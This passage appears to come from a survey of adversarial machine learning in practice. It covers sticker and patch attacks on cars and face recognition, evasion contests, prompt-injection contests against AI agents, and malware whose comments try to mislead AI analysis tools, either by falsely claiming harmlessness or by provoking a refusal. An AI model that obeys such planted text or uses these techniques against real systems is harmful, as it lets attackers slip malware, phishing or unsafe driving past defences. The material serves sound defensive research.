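Attacks on cars and security cameras use objects that the attacker can place or alter, and they have to work when a camera photographs those objects. A car also photographs a sign many times as it approaches, and the attack may have to work in nearly all of those pictures.

### Patches that work from many positions

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe the difficulties of fooling a classifier with an altered road sign. The camera's distance and angle change continuously, and the light and weather vary. Unlike most pixel attacks, an attack on a physical sign can't alter the background. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and a camera may miss a very faint change, which limits how inconspicuous the change can be.

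Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on small changes. An adversarial patch is a picture that an attacker optimises so that a model gives a chosen wrong answer whenever the patch is in view. The attacker looks for the patch

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\,t\sim T,\,l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $l$ a location in it, $t$ a transformation such as rotation or resizing, and $\hat y$ the label the attacker wants. The function $A$ pastes the transformed patch into $x$ at $l$. The attacker draws a photograph, a location and a transformation at random, pastes in the patch, and uses the gradient to adjust the patch's pixels to make $\hat y$ more likely. After many rounds, the patch works against most backgrounds and from most positions. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

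Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and an image classifier labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch on the table, the classifier labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had access to that classifier's parameters. The patch also had some effect on another developer's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the image.

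A printed patch needs the random transformations. NVIDIA built a patch without them for its traffic-light example and judged it too brittle to work as a sticker, because it would need pixel-perfect placement. Such a patch may be more useful on a screen, for example in a banner ad on a page that a model reads from screenshots.

### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues applied the same idea to a real stop sign. Their method, RP2, looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

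$$\lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The mask $M$ confines the change to sticker-shaped areas, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large changes. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The expectation averages the loss $J$ for the target label $y^*$ over pictures $x_i$ of the sign in varied conditions, and $T_i$ fits the stickers to the sign's position in each picture. The researchers shaped the stickers to resemble graffiti, which people tend to ignore.

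With black and white stickers on the sign, one classifier labeled it "speed limit 45" from all 15 stationary positions tested and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car. A second classifier output the attackers' chosen label from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

Both classifiers were research models that the team had built and attacked with full access. The researchers also cropped the pictures to the sign by hand. When they cropped semi-randomly, keeping most of the sign in view, the rates at which the classifiers gave the attackers' chosen answer fell to 70% and 60%, although they still misclassified the sign 90% and 100% of the time. A car has nobody to crop its pictures, so it needs a detector, which is a model that finds objects in a whole scene, and further software that decides what to do about them.

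### From frames to failures

A detector that misses a stop sign in most frames may still find it often enough for the car to stop. Suppose a car has a stop sign in view for four seconds, checks ten frames a second, and remembers a sign after detecting it once. If a sticker hides the sign in 90% of frames, the car misses the sign only if the sticker hides it in all 40 frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of that is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

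The result changes greatly if the car waits for several detections in a row, or if the sticker fails only when the car is near the sign. The table gives the chance that the car never registers the sign. In the last column, the sticker works in every frame for the first three seconds and in 60% of frames in the final second, so its average is still 90%.

| Detections needed in a row | Sticker equally reliable throughout | Sticker unreliable in the last second |
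|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 70% | 29% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 88% |

An attack's results may also be correlated across frames. If glare makes the sticker fail in every frame on one drive in ten, and it works in every frame on the others, its per-frame success rate is again 90%, but the car now misses the sign on 90% of drives. A per-frame rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the car will fail unless the tester also knows when the attack works and how the car combines its frames.

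### A simulated car at a stop sign

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues asked whether published sticker attacks would make an automated car run a stop sign. They tested five pairings of attack and detector. The attacks were a version of RP2 adapted to detectors and two later attacks, SIB and FTE.

The researchers printed the altered signs, filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then deleted detections in a driving simulator to match those rates. The simulated car used a standard object tracker, a route planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and speed control from the driver-assistance program openpilot. It made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

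The table gives the share of frames in which each attack hid the sign, averaged over distance, and the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line. The last two columns are for attacks the researchers redesigned.

| Detector and attack | Frames, original | Violations, original | Frames, redesigned | Violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
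| YOLO v3, SIB | 53.1% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 5.2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

None of the original attacks made the car run the stop sign. Wang and colleagues attribute this to object tracking and braking distance. A tracker accepts an object after a few detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop. SIB hid the sign from YOLO v3 well at long range, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the car tracked the sign in time to brake.

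Long distances also inflated the per-frame scores. YOLO v2 couldn't detect even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, but every miss at those distances was counted as a success for the attack in the 71.2% average. By the same average, the detector missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so RP2 added only about five percentage points.

The redesigned attacks concentrate on the distances at which a detection still affects whether the car stops. They also train on each apparent size of the sign in proportion to how often it occurs during an approach, so mostly on small sizes. On average, violations rose from zero to about 70%. Against YOLO v5, a 21-point gain in the per-frame rate was enough to raise violations at 35 mph from no runs to every run. The 10% figure at 25 mph needed a further adjustment to smooth the pattern.

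The original attacks also caused failures in some configurations. When the car braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², FTE caused violations at 35 mph in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and 50% with another. At the gentler rate, the car needs about 36 metres to stop instead of 20, so it has to detect the sign at distances where the attack works well. In a separate test, a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors led to simulated collisions in about 47% of runs on average.

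All these attackers had the detector's parameters. The simulator also deleted detections at random. Successive frames from a real camera look alike, so real misses probably come in longer runs, which are more often too long for the tracker to bridge. The zeros may therefore be too optimistic. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites them as a reason to test complete driving systems on physical hardware.

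### Rules that overrule the model

Other parts of the driving software can also compensate for a model's mistakes. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed patches in the CARLA driving simulator and tested them on three complete driving programs from a public competition. The attacker had the parameters of each program's vision model but knew nothing about the rest of the program.

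Patches meant to stop the car often worked across programs, but patches meant to steer it out of its lane had to be adapted to each one. If the model's proposed path points too far away from the next GPS point on the route, two of the programs ignore the model and steer towards that point. An attack can therefore fool the model completely and leave the steering almost unchanged. As far as Wong and colleagues know, no real vehicle uses any of the three programs.

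Such safeguards don't always prevent harm. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road made an automated lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could have reacted.

Newer driving systems use vision-language models to interpret the scene, but tests of these systems do not yet closely reproduce real driving. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) also uses the CARLA simulator, with patches meant to hide pedestrians at a crossing or change the steering on a highway. *PhysPatch* (2025) tests general-purpose models such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B on driving tasks, but not models built for driving.

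*Beyond Crash* (2026) uses a very small physical vehicle, a Donkey Car controlled by one of the three programs that Wong and colleagues tested. A phone on the car in front displays changing patches meant to lead the victim to a place the attacker has chosen.

### Altered signs in front of production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They used RP2, SIB and FTE again, this time as transfer attacks, each built on two detectors that anyone can download.

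The researchers put the signs on the roof of a car park and drove towards them at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it was needed. An attentive driver could make up for the missing symbol.

| Car and sign | Attacks that worked, out of 6 | Car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 | no |
| Car 2, stop | 2 | yes |
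| Car 2, 25 mph limit | 0 | yes |
| Car 3, 25 mph limit | 0 | yes |
| Car 4, 25 mph limit | 0 | yes |

The two successful combinations worked on all three drives, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' inventors transferred them between research models. The earlier rates did not predict which attack would do best on the cars. FTE had the highest earlier rate, at 89.8%, but failed on every car, while RP2 had the lowest, at 18.9%, and was one of the two attacks that worked.

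Part of the explanation may be that the cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the hidden sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work in every stretch of the approach long enough for the car to register it. To make the car register a false sign, it has to work in only one. If $f_j$ is the attack's success rate in stretch $j$, and the stretches are independent, the chances are

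$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_j f_j, \qquad P_{\text{false sign}}=1-\prod_j (1-f_j)$$

Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to white-box attacks on research detectors. They estimated that a car's memory would reduce RP2's average success rate from 56.8% to 6.6% and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. For transfer attacks, they estimated that SIB would hide a real sign 12.4% of the time and produce a false one 64.2% of the time. They did not test false signs on the cars.

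Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Car 1 has none and still resisted every attack, while both successful attacks were on a car with memory. The manufacturers' software is closed, so the researchers could not find out what else protected the cars.

With only three drives per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63%. The low speed probably also helped the cars, because covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph and less than 5 seconds at 25 mph. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands, but tested one model from each of four.

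### Face recognition

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face-recognition camera of the kind that controls access to buildings. A person holds a phone near their mouth, and the phone's screen shows a patch that the researchers optimised on three published face-recognition models. The best version stopped the camera from identifying the person in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier attacks. A blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition.

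The test involved only five volunteers. The protocol implies 125 trials per method, but every published rate is a multiple of 4%, as 25 trials would give, so the percentages may rest on fewer trials. The attack only stops the camera from recognising an enrolled user, so it would not help an intruder get through a locked door. It could help someone avoid a watch list, though holding a phone over their mouth may attract attention.

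Other recent attacks have targeted research models. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a wearable patch designed without access to the model's parameters. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses a phone and a sheet of glass to reflect an image into the space between the face and the camera. It reports a high success rate against five open-source models.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) considers people who want to avoid recognition in public, where they can't control how a camera captures them. It notes that physical attacks often need special equipment, fabrication or a pattern tailored to one person, which limits who can use them.

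Researchers carried out all the attacks described here. Neither the two studies by Wang and colleagues nor the test of the face-recognition camera mentions any malicious use of an optimised patch. This is only weak evidence that there has been none, because the researchers were looking for vulnerabilities, and incident databases are a better place to find such cases.

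## Contests and red-team exercises

In the tests on malware detectors, online services and cars, researchers chose both the target and the method of attack. In a contest, the organisers choose the target, define success and count the attempts, but entrants can attack however they like within the rules. Prizes or reputation give them a reason to use whatever works best. Red-team exercises, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, often work the same way. Contests and exercises of this kind give some evidence of whether skilled people use gradients when they can choose their own method.

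### Disguising phishing pages

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) was a yearly contest that began in 2019. For its 2021 phishing track, the security company CUJO AI built seven detectors that read a page's HTML code. *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (CUJO AI, 2021) explains the rules. Entrants received ten artificial phishing pages and could alter the code as long as each page still looked exactly the same in a browser. They had no access to the detectors' parameters, but each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing, and a probability below 0.1 earned a point. Ties went to the team with fewer queries. Sending each page to every detector one time took 70 queries.

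| Rank | Points (out of 70) | Queries | Queries per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 | 143 |
| 5 | 48 | 301 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 40 | 1,113 | 28 |
| 7 | 36 | 129 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 4 | 98 | 25 |
| 9 | 3 | 110,222 | 36,741 |

CUJO AI's own testers, who knew something about how the detectors worked, had needed about 5,000 queries to get a full score. The last-place entrant sent more than 300 times as many queries as the winners and earned three points, so a high score evidently required knowing what to try, not just sending many queries.

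The winners, who worked for the antivirus company Kaspersky, first considered training copies of the detectors on their outputs and attacking the copies. According to Kaspersky, they dropped this plan when they saw that another entrant already had a full score with 343 queries, because copying the detectors would have taken far more queries. They relied instead on their experience with real phishing pages and, by their own account, on luck. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed the contest's submissions and found that the third-placed entrant, Ryan Reeves, also relied only on domain expertise.

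Reeves was the first of the top four to submit a solution, and the Kaspersky team was the last. Queries alone therefore give a misleading measure of what an attack costs. If an attacker makes $Q$ queries at a cost of $c$ each and works for $T$ hours at a wage of $w$, the total cost is

$$\text{cost} = cQ + wT.$$

The contest's tie-break did not account for working time. Suppose one attacker needs 608 queries and 10 hours, while another needs 320 queries and 40 hours (the working times are invented). At $50 an hour, the second attacker spends an extra $1,500 on labour to save 288 queries, which is worthwhile only if each query costs more than about $5.20.

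Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that an attacker's time matters more than the number of queries. The submission dates are only weak evidence for this, because they don't show how many hours each team worked. The Kaspersky team may simply have started later, since another entrant already had a full score when Kaspersky joined.

A full score of 70 points also represents fewer than 70 separate successes. The seven detectors were versions of one model. CUJO AI restricted more of the features to a fixed range in each version, and Kaspersky's team noticed that the last three often gave the same scores. CUJO AI also expected that a trick would usually work on all ten pages or on none. The detectors used only HTML, and Kaspersky says real products don't rely on HTML alone. The contest is therefore better evidence of how skilled people attack a detector than of how often they would get past a commercial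 one.

### Altering malware

Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* describes the first MLSEC, in 2019, as a white-box contest. Entrants received the parameters of three malware detectors and had to alter 50 malicious Windows programs without breaking them. *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning Competition* (Ceschin and Botacin, 2021) describes how their team at the Federal University of Paraná tied for first place. The changes they describe did not require gradients, although the team had everything it needed to compute them.

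In 2020 the organisers hid the parameters of the new detectors and returned only verdicts. The prizes were $2,500 and $500 in cloud-computing credits, according to Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020). About 60 people registered, but only five evaded at least one detector with malware that still worked. Ceschin and Botacin got all 50 programs past all three detectors with 741 queries, or about five per evasion. They had an advantage because one detector was their own and another was a published model from the year before.

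CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) explains that a software fault caused the checking system to accept every altered program during the last five days of the contest, including programs that crashed. CUJO AI first named as the winner an entrant whose lead depended on this fault, and corrected the result after looking at his files. A study of malware evasion that doesn't run the altered programs could also count broken programs as successful evasions without anyone noticing.

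The 2021 contest had six detectors, so the maximum score was 300. Ceschin and Botacin's team, SECRET, won with 196 points from 600 queries. The runner-up had 167 points from 3,004 queries, and the third-placed entrant had 114 from 55,701.

A second Kaspersky team tried a transfer attack in this track. It trained a neural network on a public malware dataset, used gradient steps to choose better values for some features, and altered the programs to produce those values. Other models the team had trained on the same data rated the altered programs as much less suspicious, but five of the six contest detectors still caught them. The sixth was so weak that almost any change evaded it. Kaspersky suggests that the other detectors either ignored the altered features or removed the added data before classifying the programs.

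The team then studied which parts of a file mattered to the detectors and edited those directly. It scored about 180 points before the organisers checked whether the programs still worked. Some did not, and the team finished sixth. This is only one team's experience, but it matches the laboratory finding that an attack on a feature vector may fail when the altered vector has to be turned back into a working file.

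SECRET's altered programs also evaded some commercial antivirus products. The team's own account, SECRET (2021), reports that the average detection rate on VirusTotal, a site that runs files through many antivirus engines, fell from 73% for the original malware to 49% for the altered versions.

### How the rules shaped the malware results

To qualify in 2021, defenders needed detectors that raised false alarms on less than 1% of clean files, missed less than 10% of ordinary malware and responded within five seconds. The SECRET team also won the defence prize, with a detector it had tuned to flag files as aggressively as the rules allowed. The organisers tested false alarms on a limited set of clean files. SECRET found that, on other collections, its detector classified almost everything as malware except programs that come with Windows. Kaspersky's team found that the contest detectors often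 flagged ordinary programs such as Notepad and 7-Zip. A company could not sell a detector with so many false alarms, so the contest probably made evasion look harder than it would be against a usable product.

The reported success rate also depends heavily on what the organisers count. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) states that attackers evaded the best detectors less than 0.2% of the time across almost 90,000 submissions. But the leading entrants each got between 25 and 32 of the 50 programs past all six detectors. The best detector therefore failed on at least half of the programs when attackers could keep trying, as malware authors can.

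Even the 0.2% may be too low. The queries on SECRET's copy of the leaderboard add up to about 87,000, and the contest appears to have counted a file sent to six detectors as six queries. If so, each detector examined about 14,500 files, and SECRET's detector missed 162 of them, or 1.1%.

### Contests against AI agents

Much larger contests have since targeted AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, files or payment systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools and rules for the agent to follow. Entrants tried to make 22 models break those rules, without knowing which model they were attacking. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million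 attempts for a share of $171,800 in prizes, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The average success rate per user session was higher, at 12.7%, probably because a session could include several attempts. Prompt injections hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% when entrants typed their attacks directly to the agent. Every model eventually failed in every scenario.

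To measure transfer, the organisers tried attacks that had succeeded against each model on the others. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models usually worked well on weaker ones, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The organisers also collected 4,700 successful attacks and tested them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when given one attack per scenario, and most came close to 100% when given ten. These figures apply to an attacker who already has attacks that worked on some model, so a beginner would do worse.

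A follow-up contest tested 13 models, most of them newer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts by 464 people, or 3.2%. Entrants could use only prompt injection, and in most scenarios they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing what it had done. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate is close to the 2025 contest's, but this doesn't show that models had stopped improving, because the scenarios, models and definition of success had all changed.

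Transfer rates again depended on which model an attack had first succeeded against. Of the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the selected attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An operator who tests an agent only with attacks collected from weaker models could therefore greatly overestimate its security.

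### One attempt or many

A low success rate per attempt may give little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently at Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts and 99% after 1,000. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so entrants did not run out of attacks that worked.

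But the formula can also exaggerate the danger, because some scenarios are much harder than others. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in 13. Some of the difference may come from entrants making more attempts on some scenarios than others, but Opus probably also had a few serious weaknesses and resisted well elsewhere, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios.

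An operator needs both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded. Which matters more depends on whether the attacker can practise. An attacker who sends a single untested email to another person's agent has roughly the per-attempt chance of success, while one who can rehearse against the same model can choose an attack that has already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Rehearsal could therefore raise the chance of success from 0.5% to around 50%, provided the attacker can reproduce the victim's setup closely enough.

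Entrants in the contest could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The extra information probably did raise the rates, but they aren't a mathematical upper bound because they average over beginners and experts. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and an expert working alone might do much better than the average.

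### People against automated attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared human and automated attackers on 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence had success rates above 90% against most of them.

Nasr and colleagues attacked language-model defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Against one defence, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. But they still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend the other methods.

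Methods that need little computation, such as PGD, break the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than people can, whereas people are more effective against language models. Words, unlike pixels, can't change gradually, and a small change in wording may affect a language model unpredictably. A white-box test that uses only gradients may therefore be close to the worst case for an image classifier but far from it for a language model.

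The human figure includes every case in which at least one participant succeeded, so the gap between 69% and 100% doesn't mean that a typical person beats the search program. If 500 people each had only a 1% chance against some defence, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. The comparison also doesn't control for the time or money each side spent. It does show that a defence can withstand an automated attack and still fail against people.

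### Contestants and criminals

Most entrants in these contests are professionals or researchers. In CUJO AI's survey after the 2021 MLSEC, half the respondents had a background in information security, 38% in machine learning and 12% in software engineering. Many criminals probably have less expertise, but they can buy tools from people who have more.

Contestants also have permission to attack, so they don't risk losing an account or being prosecuted for a failed attempt. One entrant could therefore send 110,222 queries to the phishing detectors, whereas a real service might have blocked the sender. The only penalty in MLSEC was a lower rank in a tie. Even so, when the organisers introduced this rule in 2020, CUJO AI noticed that entrants submitted their files much more slowly and seemed more cautious.

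Other rules make attacks harder than they would be in practice. A phishing page can convince a victim without matching the original pixel for pixel. The 2021 malware rules banned a common way of packaging malicious programs, and SECRET objected that real attackers would use whatever was easiest. The organisers replied that antivirus software would catch such programs when they ran. Contestants also have to attack the targets they are given, whereas a criminal who fails against one company can try another.

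Prizes affect how hard entrants try and what they aim for. The 2025 agent contest paid less than $3 per success on average, and its leaderboards rewarded the number and speed of successes. That encourages entrants to reuse an attack in as many scenarios as possible, whereas a thief might spend weeks on one valuable account. A target may survive a contest only because breaking it was too much work for the prize. SECRET, for instance, says it ran out of time for the malware programs that needed special treatment. A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one because it proves that someone with the access the contest allowed can carry it out.

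Newer contests test systems closer to those in use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in real products. Entrants in the bounty have to get past more than the model, but unlike real attackers, they have permission.

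## What attackers have been observed doing

Unlike contest winners, criminals rarely publish their methods, so researchers have to infer them from the phishing pages, malware, spam and web pages that criminals leave behind. Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom work for Meta and the security company Norton, used such evidence to argue that real attackers don't compute gradients. According to their slides, the idea goes back to a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

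### The argument and the incident record

The slogan claims both that attackers get past machine-learning systems by simple means and that they never use gradients. A few good examples are enough to show the first, but no number of examples can prove that attackers never use gradients, because the next attacker might use them.

In August 2022 the team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. According to the slides, the team found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

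This search is weak evidence about whether attackers use gradients, because the database includes only failures that somebody noticed and thought worth recording. A phishing page that gets past a filter is too ordinary for anyone to report. The same paper describes phishers who troubled a commercial detector with simple tricks in July 2022, yet the database has few reports of such attacks. Because the search misses common attacks like these, it can't rule out rarer ones that use gradients.

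Researchers had also mostly studied other areas. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Experiments used images in 63% of the papers and malware, phishing or network intrusions in only 5%. One paper in five tested a system in real use.

### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

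The team's main field evidence comes from a security company whose phishing detector sends uncertain cases to human analysts. The detector combines several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare screenshots and look for input forms. It examined hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. The researchers considered only pages that imitated the 40 domains phishers copied most often, 9,174 of which the detector had marked as uncertain.

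Two of the researchers searched the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after looking at 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. The team's poster attributes most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted.

About a quarter of the 100 candidates restyled the company's name, nearly as many blurred the logo, and a fifth cropped something. Smaller groups stretched the logo, swapped it for another or left it out. A few put patterns behind the logo, stacked several forms on top of each other or misspelled the words around the login box, as in "Passwrd". Many pages combined two tricks. Most of these tricks interfere with software that reads text in pictures, and phishers have used them for decades.

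Most of these changes fall far outside the limits of a pixel benchmark.

The counts may include phishers who were not trying to evade a detector, since a blurred logo can result from careless copying. The pages also did not fully evade the detector, which passed them to analysts instead of clearing them.

Phishers facing the company's detector had little chance to run a query attack. To learn how the detector classified a phishing page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, load the page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist. Repeating this hundreds of times would take far longer than blurring a logo.

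### Half a million reported pages

A later study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), used a much larger collection that did not depend on one detector's uncertain classifications. The researchers took web addresses from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which pools reports from security companies, banks and internet providers. They visited the addresses between July 2021 and July 2023 and kept 451,514 pages that imitated 270 brands. They then ran the pages through detectors from published research, which compare a page's appearance with stored pictures of well-known brands.

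The researchers ran six detectors on the large collection. For brands whose pictures the detectors had stored, they missed 38.6% of the pages on average, and the best missed 19%. A seventh detector relied on paid web searches, so the researchers ran it on a sample of 4,190 pages, and it caught 22% of them.

Many of these failures involved no evasion. Companies redesign their logos, and a detector that stores only the old logo will miss an unaltered copy of the new one. When the researchers added newer logos to the list used by one detector, Phishpedia, its detection rate on known brands rose from 74.5% to 88.0%.

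Ji and colleagues also checked 6,000 failures by hand and identified 13 kinds of visible manipulation. One page showed Facebook's name in capitals and a different typeface. Others changed a logo's colour, and some had no logo, which leaves a logo-based detector with nothing to compare.

Some phishing pages had no login form, which defeats PhishIntention, a detector that looks for a place to enter a password before it raises an alarm. Its designers added the check to reduce false alarms, and it works. PhishIntention flagged none of 2,500 snapshots of legitimate pages, whereas Phishpedia, which has no such check, flagged 16%. But about half of the 4,190 sampled phishing pages asked for no password, and PhishIntention caught only 49% of the sample.

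The researchers created the study's gradient-perturbed logos for a separate robustness test and did not find them on phishing pages.

Visible changes also work for attackers whose audience wants to see the picture. *Stealthy Porn*, a 2019 study by Kan Yuan and colleagues, examined sexual images that underground advertisers had posted on social media. The advertisers had no reason to hide the alterations from people, so they added visible noise and distortion while leaving enough of the picture clear to attract customers.

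### Why spammers have to pass every layer

A phisher who fools a classifier may still reach the victim. A spammer on Facebook usually has more to get past, because the content classifier is only the last of four layers, after checks for automation, illegitimate access and abnormal behaviour. Let $m_i$ be the share of the posts reaching layer $i$ that the layer fails to stop. The share of all posts that get through is

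$$P_{\text{through}} = m_1\,m_2\,m_3\,m_4 .$$

Facebook's account gives no figures, so suppose, for illustration, that each layer stops 80% of what reaches it, making every $m_i$ 0.2. Of 10,000 spam posts, 16 get through. If the spammer finds an adversarial example that always fools the content classifier, $m_4$ rises to 1 and 80 posts get through. The spammer would do better to buy stolen accounts instead and imitate their owners well enough to satisfy the second and third layers, because 400 posts would then get through.

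Apruzzese and colleagues explain why professional spammers can't easily avoid the early layers. A single spam post earns very little, since few people who see an advertisement for counterfeit sunglasses will buy a pair. Spammers therefore have to reach a large audience quickly, usually with automated tools, and ordinary users don't behave like that. Posting slowly and carefully is harder to catch, but it costs more than a spam post normally earns. Few spammers try it, so Facebook can tolerate its behaviour checks missing them.

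The calculation changes for someone with a genuine account who wants to post one forbidden picture by hand. This person gives the first three layers little to detect, so $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are all close to 1, and the content classifier is almost the only obstacle. With the same invented figures, an adversarial example raises this person's chance of success from 20% to 100%. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, most of the violations that reach the fourth layer are small in scale and come from real users. The classifier's robustness therefore matters most against these users, who are the least likely to know how to compute a gradient, though they could use a tool that someone else built.

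According to the poster, only a small portion of malicious actions get past the whole system, and those that do take great effort. This is the company's assessment of its own defence, and outsiders have no data to check it.

### Malware with messages for AI analysts

In 2022, phishers and spammers mostly attacked the system around the model, or changed the model's inputs in ways that would have worked against older software too. Since then, some malware authors have begun to target the language models that security companies now use to work out what suspicious files do. The companies extract text from a file and give it to the model, which may follow a sentence that reads like an instruction.

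*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 such samples from four malware families, which Cisco's security group Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI tools that they need not analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, although the script contains no code that does this.

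Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors. Copying two lines of text takes little effort and requires no understanding of the model that will process them.

ESET, a Slovak security company, found a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script was designed to install MATCHBOIL, a program that downloads other malware, and the group had added a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET calls this technique GuardBreaker and concludes that the group wanted a language model to refuse the request and stop reading before it reached the malicious code. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy organisations and has given Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence,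 access to its victims.

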